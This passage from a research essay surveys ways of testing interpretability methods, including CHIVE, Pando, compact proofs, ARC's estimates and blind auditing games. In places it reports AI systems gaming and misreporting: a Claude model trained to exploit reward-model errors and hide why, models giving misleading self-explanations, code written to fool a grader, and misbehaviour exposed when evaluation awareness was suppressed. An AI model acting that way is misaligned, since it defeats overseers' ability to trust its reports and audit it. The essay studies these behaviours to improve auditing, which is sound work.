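*Validity* requires the training to have covered the kind of state that the intervention creates. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a model designed to meet both conditions. During training, they hid some of the input tokens and had the model fill them in, so hiding a token later to test whether it mattered creates a kind of state that the training covered. A change to a concept is valid if the new value stays within the range that occurred in training. Steerling-8B also computes each output score as a sum of contributions from concepts, plus a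 remainder, so the effect of changing one contribution is known exactly.

The exactness covers only the last step, from concepts to output, not how the model arrived at the concepts. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model. The explanation's predictions can also match the model's behaviour when a label is wrong. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" also encodes gender. The explanation would correctly predict the effect of changing the variable, but someone relying on the label would misunderstand what had changed.

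None of the Claude interventions meets the validity condition, since Anthropic didn't train those models on swapped or subtracted activations. Applying the condition strictly would rule out nearly every intervention on an ordinary model, which seems excessive for results with a specific named output. A model in a state it couldn't process would be unlikely to answer questions about China's capital, language and continent correctly after a single swap. The objection is stronger for the evaluation-awareness results, because a confused model might also misbehave more often. Researchers can check for this by subtracting random directions of the same size, which should cause as much confusion without removing the concept.

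### Mechanisms and levers

A *lever* is anything inside a model that researchers can change to alter the model's behaviour reliably. A lever is part of a mechanism only if the model also uses it when researchers don't intervene. The diagonal direction in the two-unit layer is a lever but isn't part of the mechanism.

There is good evidence that the model uses the concept "spider" in the riddle. The concept appears in the unaltered model, swapping it gives the named answer, and the swap works earlier in the model than swapping the answer. Gurnee and colleagues also found part of the mechanism that carries such concepts from one token to later ones. In another experiment, they inserted a concept while the model read a question about its own thoughts, and the model named the concept 54% of the time. The rate fell to 9% when they ablated the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that relay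 lens directions most strongly, but it did not fall when they ablated random heads.

The swap still shows only that the model passes through "spider" on its way to 8, not how it gets from webs to spiders or how it looks up the number of legs. Nanda's commentary distinguishes finding a model's variables from finding its algorithms, and places the Jacobian lens firmly in the first category. Gurnee and colleagues also say they haven't worked out what causes a concept to enter the workspace. These results give ambitious interpretability some of the nodes in an explanation, but most of the connections remain to be found.

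So far, the direction that Anthropic subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 is mainly a tool for changing the model's behaviour. Subtracting it was useful because it exposed misbehaviour that the company's ordinary tests had missed. But a model without that direction may differ from one that has good reason to think a situation is real, so we can't treat the 8% as the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave outside a test.

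## Predictions about inputs nobody has yet tried

An explanation can fit a model's past behaviour just because a researcher chose it to fit. Philosophers of science call this *accommodation* and contrast it with *prediction*, in which the researcher commits to an answer without using the result. Suppose a model has answered ten yes-or-no questions, and a researcher can choose among a thousand worthless explanations, each amounting to a separate series of coin flips. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten answers, so there is about a 62% chance that at least one does. But the chosen explanation has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of also matching the next ten answers.

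The result can already exist when the researcher makes the prediction, as long as it had no influence on the explanation. Testing on new inputs also avoids the objection that interventions can put the model into an abnormal state, because the model is processing ordinary text.

*Counterfactual simulatability* is the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will do on related inputs. Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2023 as a test of the explanations that language models give for their own answers. If a model's stated reason for rejecting a loan is that the applicant's income is too low, an observer should expect a higher income to change the answer. Observers can guess a good deal without any explanation, so the useful figure is the gain:

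$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

### Failures derived from a mechanism

Gao and colleagues found a circuit that closes flat lists with one bracket and nested lists with two, and it led them to a failure they had not been looking for. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, rather than counting the brackets, and a later head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. With $b$ open brackets among $n$ tokens, the average is $b/n$, so it depends on the length of the text as well as the depth of the list. The table uses invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

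| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets the model closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One (right) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a stray open bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues found that the whole model, not just the isolated circuit, did fail on longer lists. They also used the circuit to design attacks with stray brackets. They say they derived the failure on longer lists from the circuit and then confirmed it, so it counts as a prediction. It would be more impressive if they had compared it with guesses from people who hadn't seen the circuit, since many people would expect a small model to do worse on long inputs. The circuit implies more specifically that the model should fail on long nested lists but not on long flat ones.

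In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) made predictions about many inputs at once. They used tasks whose mechanisms earlier researchers had at least partly identified. In one, the model has to judge whether an item's price lies between two bounds. They then changed something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. These changes made the model less accurate, and they tried to predict which of its answers would still be right.

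Huang and colleagues' best method takes the model's internal value for a key variable on the new input and inserts it while the model processes older inputs that it answered correctly. If the model then gives the same answer as it gave on the new input, it is probably still using the familiar mechanism on that input, so the method predicts that the answer is correct. The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across five tasks, their method improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods, such as relying on the model's confidence.

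The method was fitted on familiar inputs, without the correct answers to the new ones, so these are real predictions. But using it requires running the model on each new input and reading both the model's activations and its answer. People can therefore use it to flag answers that are likely to be wrong, but not to forecast what the model will say.

An explanation can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs without identifying the mechanism that causes it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studied models that either judge whether brackets balance or turn English statements into questions. Attention patterns that track violations predicted which models would apply a hierarchical rule to new kinds of input, yet causal analysis suggested that these patterns suppressed the hierarchical behaviour. The paper argues that prediction can be valuable even without a causal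 explanation, but ambitious interpretability requires identifying the cause as well.

All of these tasks were narrow, and the researchers chose them in advance. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures to generalise as a significant challenge for current interpretability.

### CHIVE: unexpected behaviour in real conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether interpretability tools help to predict behaviours that nobody planted or chose beforehand. The researchers, from Anthropic and its Fellows Program, built an automated procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which works as follows:

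1. Run a target model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. Have another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag behaviours that look unexpected.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, run the target model 30 more times on each version, and measure how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. Have a judge score how well these experiments support the agent's explanation, and keep only the investigations that score well.

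In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script that contained the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down, and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses (87%), usually describing it as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. With the names `upper` and `lower`, it appeared 57% of the time, and adding a comment to explain what `max` and `min` did only reduced it to 73%. Gemma was evidently relying on the names instead of the arithmetic.

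Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the agent's written explanations to be partly wrong, so they relied only on the measured outcomes to decide what was true. They turned each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Claims counted as true if the rate had moved by at least 50 points and false if it had moved by at most 15. Even the false claims were plausible, because the agent had chosen to test them. After removing vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once, and results that did not replicate, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

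A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some versions of the predictor could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. The first, an *activation oracle*, is a model that answers questions about another model's activations. The second, a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), turns activations into text and is trained to rebuild the activations from that text. The third was an SAE with a written description of each feature. All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier audits of models with planted behaviours.

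None of them helped here, as the AUROC scores show:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The researchers tried hard to overturn this result. They varied the number of tool calls and the number of tokens per call, but the gain stayed between −0.012 and +0.004. They had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. They also repeated the test on a second target model, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and on all 4,433 Gemma claims before filtering. The tools gave no gain in any of these tests.

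### Descriptions without causes

The predictor did use the tools. In one exploratory example, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt stressed that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from models that can't, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

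In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from a default setting in an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped it from looking up xqc. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter.

The main problem, according to Karvonen and colleagues, is that the tools describe both a feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. Of the 479 claims they examined where the edit changed the behaviour, only three had an explicit statement in the predictor's selected NLA text that the feature caused the behaviour. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they mostly repeated what was already in the conversation. Adding them to the conversation-only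 prediction improved its AUROC by just 0.001.

Because of the missing link, the predictor also answered too often that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did.

This may explain why the same kinds of tool do better in audits. A model trained to hide a secret word may represent that word in its activations even though it appears nowhere in the conversation, so someone reading the activations can look for something that doesn't belong. A natural mistake usually has a visible cause, but it is hard to work out which of several visible things is responsible.

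A defender of the tools could reply that they are meant to suggest hypotheses for people to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues checked the four case studies in which the NLA's makers had used it this way. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for their best guesses at the cause. For every behaviour and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The comparison is a little unfair to the NLA, because the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes. One of the four causes, that Claude plans its rhymes in advance, had also been public since March 2025, so it might have been in the training data of a model trained later.

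The test is also limited because anyone who can run the model can find out what an edit does by trying it, so the predictions are only a stand-in for questions that nobody can check. The test excluded steering and activation patching because they come too close to running the experiment. The effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without running the edited model, so nobody knows the best possible score. Karvonen and colleagues also note that most of the behaviours were fairly simple, while Anthropic's published model evaluations use these tools on more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader.

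Even so, they think the result matters for those evaluations. A claim such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would have refrained had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate, which is a prediction about a case nobody ran. They conclude that causal claims based on such tools should be treated only as suggestive evidence until the tools do better. That seems right for tools that only describe activations. But the test doesn't show whether an account of the connections between features, which is the goal of ambitious interpretability, would have made such predictions possible.

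### Pando: rules planted in 720 models

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested circuit tracing and a range of other tools on 720 *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a known property so that researchers can score methods for finding it. Each was a copy of the small model Gemma-2-2B, trained to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model is given ten facts about a request, including the risk level, whether logging is on and how much oversight there is. The hidden rule depends on one to four of these facts.

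They also trained a third of the models to give the true reason after each answer and another third to give a false reason based on different facts. They did not train the rest to explain their answers.

Each test of a tool gave GPT-5.1 ten inputs, with the model's answer and the tool's output for each. GPT-5.1 proposed a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to the other 90 inputs. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

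| Added to the ten examples | No explanation training | Faithful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When models explained themselves truthfully, reading their explanations worked best. When explanations were absent or misleading, only the two gradient-based methods, plain gradients and relevance patching, gave a consistent gain, of about 3 to 5 points. The simplest saliency maps use plain gradients on pixels, while here they were applied to words. Relevance patching refines the same idea. SAE features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

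The likely reason is close to the one in CHIVE. Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each method's scores came from whether a fact was part of the rule. The share was about 56% for relevance patching, 19% for plain gradients, and at most about 2% for the SAE methods and another tool that reads activations directly. The methods that read activations directly mostly reflected which facts were in the input, whether or not the model used them.

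Gradients were more useful for finding the relevant facts than for recovering the whole rule. On models without explanation training, relevance patching scored 78.4% for naming the relevant facts (a score that penalises both omissions and false alarms), compared with 61.6% for the ten examples alone. Ten examples are seldom enough to determine cut-offs such as "risk above 70". For rules that used four facts, every method was between 57% and 61% accurate, not far above guessing. Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code try 78 variations over about 25 hours, and the best improved on relevance patching by only 1 or 2 points.

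Zhong and colleagues argue that if tools perform poorly in such a simple setting, they are unlikely to work in real audits. This is less convincing for SAEs and circuit tracing. The SAEs and transcoders came from an existing collection for Gemma 2, trained before these models learned their rules, so they may have had no features that matched those rules. Tools fitted to the altered models might do better. The circuit traces were also so long that the researchers had to cut them to about 200,000 tokens.

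### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can improve the best possible predictor:

$$\text{gain} \le \sqrt{\frac{I}{2}}$$

Here $I$ is the information that the tool's output provides about the model's answer on a new input, beyond what the input, the examples and any explanation already provide. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A tool that provides 0.02 nats can therefore add at most $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$, or 10 percentage points. The proof has four steps:

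1. If the probability of "yes" is $p$, the best guess is right with probability $\tfrac12 + |p - \tfrac12|$.
2. If the tool's output changes that probability to $q$, this quantity can't rise by more than $|q - p|$.
3. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality says that $|q - p| \le \sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.
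4. The average of $D$ over all the outputs the tool might give is $I$. The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, which gives the limit.

Suppose "yes" and "no" start equally likely, and the tool moves the probability of "yes" to 0.6 half the time and 0.4 the other half. The best guess is then right 60% of the time instead of 50%. The tool provided about 0.02 nats, and this gain is almost the largest that 0.02 nats allows. If the probability instead starts at 0.9 and moves to 0.95 or 0.85, the tool provides about 0.014 nats, enough to allow a gain of up to 8.5 points. But the best guess is "yes" either way, so accuracy doesn't improve.

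The theorem formalises a problem that Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder. If prompting already reveals everything relevant about the rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can help an ideal predictor. A study might still credit a tool with a gain because the baseline prompts left out the right questions.

GPT-5.1 isn't an ideal predictor, though, so a tool could raise its accuracy just by helping it make better use of the ten examples. The Pando results give some evidence of this. A simple program designed around the fact that the hidden rules were decision trees, but with no access to the models' internals, scored 77.1% on models without explanation training and 78.5% on models with misleading explanations. Relevance patching scored 79.7% and 78.7% respectively. At least some of its gain over GPT-5.1 alone could therefore have come from better reasoning about the same ten examples.

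### Models' explanations of themselves

Zhong and colleagues trained their models to explain themselves truthfully or falsely. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied the explanations 18 models give without such training, including models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They gave each model a short profile of a person and asked it to make a judgement, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain it. Five other models then predicted the first model's judgement on a second profile from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. They made these predictions once with the explanation and once without.

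To compare models fairly, Mayne and colleagues divided the gain by the room for improvement:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the normalised gain is $0.09/0.30 = 30\%$. Every model's explanations raised accuracy, by about 4 to 11 points, or a normalised gain of 11% to 37%.

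Some explanations were very misleading. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, and its stated principle was to avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

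Any plausible explanation might have produced the gains, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations did better in every family, but only by about 2 to 4 points of normalised gain. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Explanations from a model with no access to the original's internals therefore provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The remainder is some evidence that models have information about themselves that an outside observer can't infer.

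Karvonen and colleagues found neither effect. The target models' ordinary explanations did not help any of five predictors on CHIVE's claims. They suggest the tasks may explain the difference, since judgements about structured profiles are quite unlike odd behaviours in open-ended conversations. CHIVE also selects behaviours because they are unexpected, so the most plausible reason is less likely to be the true one.

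The researchers then trained models on CHIVE's results to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B improved until they did about as well as Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. But in a separate test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other model learned to predict its own, so there was no sign that either had private knowledge of itself. Training the Qwen models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

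The models Mayne and colleagues studied had no clear reason to misreport how they reached their answers. The researchers leave open whether a model's explanations would still be informative if it were trying to hide its reasoning, which is when an auditor would most need another source of evidence.

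## Explanations precise enough to prove or estimate a model's accuracy

CHIVE and Pando tested predictions about one edit or one input at a time. In a stricter test, researchers derive a fact about the model's behavior across all inputs, such as its accuracy, from its weights and an explanation of them, without running the model on many examples. They judge the explanation only by how much it helps them do this. Some researchers try to prove a minimum accuracy, and others try to estimate the accuracy closely.

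### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned explanations of models into proofs about their accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are $64^4$ possible inputs (about 16.8 million), few enough to check every one. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

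Each model has one attention head. It attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copies what it attends to into the output.

A simplified version shows how this helps with a proof. Suppose that copying is perfect, so the model outputs whichever number gets the most attention in total, and let $a(t)$ be the attention that one copy of the number $t$ gets. If the largest number in the input is $m$, the toughest competition it can face is three copies of $m-1$. The model is therefore right on every input if

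$$a(m) > 3\,a(m-1) \quad \text{for every } m \text{ from 1 to 63}$$

That takes 63 comparisons instead of 16.8 million runs. With a factor of 3.4 at every step, all 63 hold, and the proof guarantees 100% accuracy.

Now suppose one step is weaker, and 41 gets only 2.5 times as much attention as 40. The comparison fails for $m = 41$, so the proof guarantees nothing about the 285,935 inputs whose largest number is 41, and the guaranteed accuracy falls to 98.3%. But the model would get only four inputs wrong, the four arrangements of one 41 and three 40s. A longer proof that also counted the copies of each number would show this.

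The real proofs involve the same trade-off. Each combines a calculation with a general argument that the calculation never overestimates a model's accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation, while running the model on every input gives the exact figure but takes the most computation. An explanation is useful if it gives a better trade-off than these two extremes.

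| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate the model's parts and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation to check still fewer cases | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without using the fact that some parts barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

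The last two rows show that a better explanation can strengthen the guarantee, since using one more fact about the model doubled it with about the same amount of computation. The researchers also compared models using proofs of the same type. In some of these proofs, they assumed that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. The guarantee tended to be tighter for models that fit this assumption better, but even for the type of proof with the clearest trend, the fit accounted for only 41% of the variation in tightness. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers can use compact proofs to grade explanations found by other methods.

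The guarantee falls to 70%, even though the explanation is nearly right, because a proof has to cover the worst case. Researchers must in effect replace whatever their explanation leaves out with the most damaging values, rather than average ones. These worst cases compound when a proof approximates several parts of the model separately. For example, the attention pattern comes from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues could approximate the product with little error, but when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their upper limit on the total error was orders of magnitude too high and the guarantee became useless.

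They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why small errors in a network don't accumulate. This would be a serious problem for models larger than theirs, which had one layer and no MLPs. They also concede that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the models. As one remedy, they suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

### Estimates that compete with sampling

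The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped to fund the work on compact proofs, has taken this approach. In an early attempt, *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), Gabriel Wu looked for a way to estimate the average probability that a model gives to the right answer on the same kind of task. ARC now calls such a figure a *mechanistic estimate*, meaning that researchers or an algorithm deduce it from the model's structure, without assuming that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones.

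Take a single neuron that computes $0.6x + 0.8y$ and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If $x$ and $y$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the weighted sum follows the same distribution, because $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$. The neuron's average output is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399$$

Someone who ran the neuron on 10,000 random inputs and took the average would typically be off by about 0.006.

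In a whole network, sampling is much harder to beat. Its expected squared error after $N$ runs is the variance of the output divided by $N$, however complicated the network is. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets out a conjecture, the matching sampling principle, that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well. For every network there should be an explanation, not much longer than the list of the network's weights, that allows an algorithm to achieve

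$$(\text{estimate} - \text{true average})^2 \le \frac{\text{variance of the output}}{N}$$

in about the time that $N$ runs would take.

As stated, this has a loophole, because the "explanation" could simply be the answer. ARC therefore requires the algorithm to answer randomly chosen questions about the network and to match sampling on average across those questions.

ARC wants to compete with sampling mainly because sampling fails for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is $10^{-18}$, so someone would need about $10^{18}$ random runs to see it once. A researcher who knew this structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in total. An explanation would have to supply this kind of knowledge, although real networks won't divide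 so neatly.

ARC doesn't require that people can understand the explanation, which could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm could therefore pass this test without giving people the understanding that ambitious interpretability aims for. ARC accepts this and says "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach.

### AlgZoo

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC presented it as a challenge to ambitious interpretability, which it thinks has put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones.

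ARC has spent the most time on models that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These recurrent networks read the numbers one at a time and update a small set of neurons after each.

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Does the estimate match sampling? | Does ARC claim full understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Far better | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly | More or less |
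| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No adequate estimate | No |

With only two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, the smallest of these networks has to pick the smaller one. It decides by the sign of $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where the positive coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four regions, the larger coefficient is on the side that guarantees the right answer. In the other two, the network is reliable only if the coefficients are nearly equal, and they agree to about one part in $2^{11}$. The inputs it gets wrong therefore form a thin sliver, making up about

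$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

of the total. This is very close to the measured error rate, and sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to find it.

ARC uses *surprise accounting* to decide whether it fully understands a model. The method adds up the surprise in everything the researchers had to check, plus any surprise that remains about the model's accuracy. A fact as likely as a coin landing heads counts as one bit. For the smallest network, the total is 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in the four easy regions, and 11 for the near-equality in each of the other two.

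ARC counts a model as fully understood if this total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model, and thinks 40 plausibly meets this standard. The standard also excludes explanations that are just long lists of checks. In a much deeper network, the number of regions would grow exponentially, and the total surprise from checking them all would far exceed the information in the weights.

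ARC explained the 32-parameter network in a similar way, but used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. For the 432-parameter network, it looked for features instead. One neuron approximately stores the largest number so far, not counting the latest. Other neurons store the maximum with a different number left out. These values are useful because the maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and then it drops to the second largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, better than the trained one, although it has 22 neurons instead of 16.

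This covers only five of the trained network's 16 neurons. Most of the others have denser connections, and ARC couldn't match most of them to neurons in the handmade network. ARC also didn't work out how its approximation errors add up, which was the main obstacle for Gross and colleagues too. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if an estimate matched sampling for this network.

Readers have since attempted the challenge. One reader closely fitted the activity of four neurons with a formula based on the two largest numbers so far in the input, but had not examined the other neurons or fully worked out how the weights produce this pattern. An estimate would require deducing such patterns from the weights instead of observing them.

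### Progress on untrained networks

The clearest success since AlgZoo is on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks made only of MLP layers with random weights. Its method extends the calculation for one neuron to whole layers. It starts with the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the means and correlations of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. The activations of later layers aren't exactly normally distributed, so the method also tracks corrections, using more of them when a smaller error is needed.

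For a fixed number of layers, they proved that when the target error is small enough, sampling takes longer than their method by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, but the method also worked in experiments with the more common kind, which sets negative values to zero. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

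The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the advantage is even greater for rare events. Using about as much computation as $N$ runs, the method sometimes estimated to within 30% probabilities a hundred times smaller than $1/N$. But it often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code for the hardware.

ARC's good result on random networks gives it a starting point, although such a result would usually be a warning sign, as it was for SAE descriptions. If a trained network's behaviour differs greatly from an estimate that works for random networks, training has presumably added structure that the estimate misses. Ambitious interpretability is about that structure, but ARC can't yet handle it in general. Training can make subtle relationships among many neurons important, and the current method would leave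 them out. In 2025, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained.

An Alignment Research Center (ARC) researcher, speaking only for himself in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem about describing learned structure and using it in an estimate. He says continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

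### Whether the test is too strict

The main objection to this test is that it gives almost no credit for partial understanding, even when it is true and useful. ARC learned enough from five neurons to design a more accurate network, but this earns no credit until somebody turns it into an estimate. Gao and colleagues used their nesting circuit to predict that the model would fail on longer lists, without estimating the model's accuracy.

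In principle, an estimate can be partly right, but the scale is steep. Suppose that an explanation of the 432-parameter network led someone to estimate its accuracy at 90%, when the true figure is 95.3%. Sampling would do equally well with

$$N = \frac{0.953 \times 0.047}{(0.953 - 0.90)^2} \approx 16$$

runs. An estimate of 95% would be worth about 5,000 runs. A researcher could make a great deal of progress in understanding the network and still do worse than someone who ran it twenty times.

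It is very hard to pass this test with an explanation that is merely plausible. "The network keeps track of the largest number so far" is roughly true of some neurons, but nobody could use it to work out whether the network's accuracy is 95% or 60%. Researchers also can't raise their score by choosing a convenient ablation, as they can with circuits, because anyone can check the answer by running the model. They could still get one number right by luck, or adjust their method until it gave the known answer. To guard against this, ARC adds noise to the weights, which changes the accuracy, and measures the method's average error over many noisy copies.

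So passing the test is strong evidence for an explanation, but failing it is only weak evidence against one. The test is also hard to apply to language models, because it needs a formula for success and a precise description of the inputs. Nobody has a formula for whether a model is scheming, and ARC has spent only a little time on how to learn the distribution of inputs from real data.

ARC argues that understanding AlgZoo's tiny networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model, because language models can easily do the same tasks. This is persuasive as a claim about full understanding, but a small network isn't necessarily easier to understand than a part of a large one that does the same job. A network with only 16 neurons may have to use each of them for several purposes. Gao and colleagues found that widening sparse models without adding nonzero weights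 made them easier to interpret, so the 432-parameter network may be hard to understand partly because it is so small.

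## Finding hidden behaviours in blind audits

In an *auditing game*, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and a second group tries to find it without being told what it is. The first group can grade the second group's report because it knows the answer, whereas nobody knows in advance what hidden behaviours, if any, a real model has.

The result means most when the game is *held out*, so that knowledge of the answer influenced neither the investigators nor their tools. It is fairly easy to keep the answer from the investigators. But if someone adjusts the SAE they use until it displays the planted behaviour, the result shows only that a person who already knows the behaviour can find it.

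Investigators can also win without learning anything about the model's internals, for example by asking the model the right question. A win is therefore evidence for interpretability only if investigators do better with access to the internals than without it.

### A model trained to please its graders

Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, which scores responses as a human judge might. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a secret aim of getting high scores from reward models, even by exploiting their mistakes. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that includes chocolate. They trained the model on documents describing these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and never to admit why. The model also exploited the other five.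 Because the behaviours had nothing in common except the high scores, this was good evidence that the model had learned the general aim and not just the 47 behaviours it was trained to perform.

Four teams investigated the model, with varying access to it and to its training data. After a period of open-ended work, Anthropic told them about one of the behaviours and asked them to identify its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

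One researcher on the best team found the crucial documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the SAE features that activated, and found one for reward-model errors. The training text that activated this feature most strongly included the planted documents.

Semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, found the same kind of documents as the SAE just as well when given the same sentence. It didn't use the audited model, so finding these documents didn't require extracting a secret from the model, which is what Anthropic first thought the SAE had done.

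The SAE did better on a different query. When the researchers searched the training data for the model's chocolate omelette recipe, they found only other recipes. But the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model errors. Turning these features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

So the SAE could link a behaviour to its cause, which is close to what ambitious interpretability aims for, but the teams didn't need that link to win. Once they had found the documents, they could read the list of errors or ask the model for it. Having the training data was nearly enough to win this game. It may also have been necessary, but one team's failure is weak evidence of that, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared. It also warns that a real flaw may not trace back to a small set of documents.

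### Automated investigators

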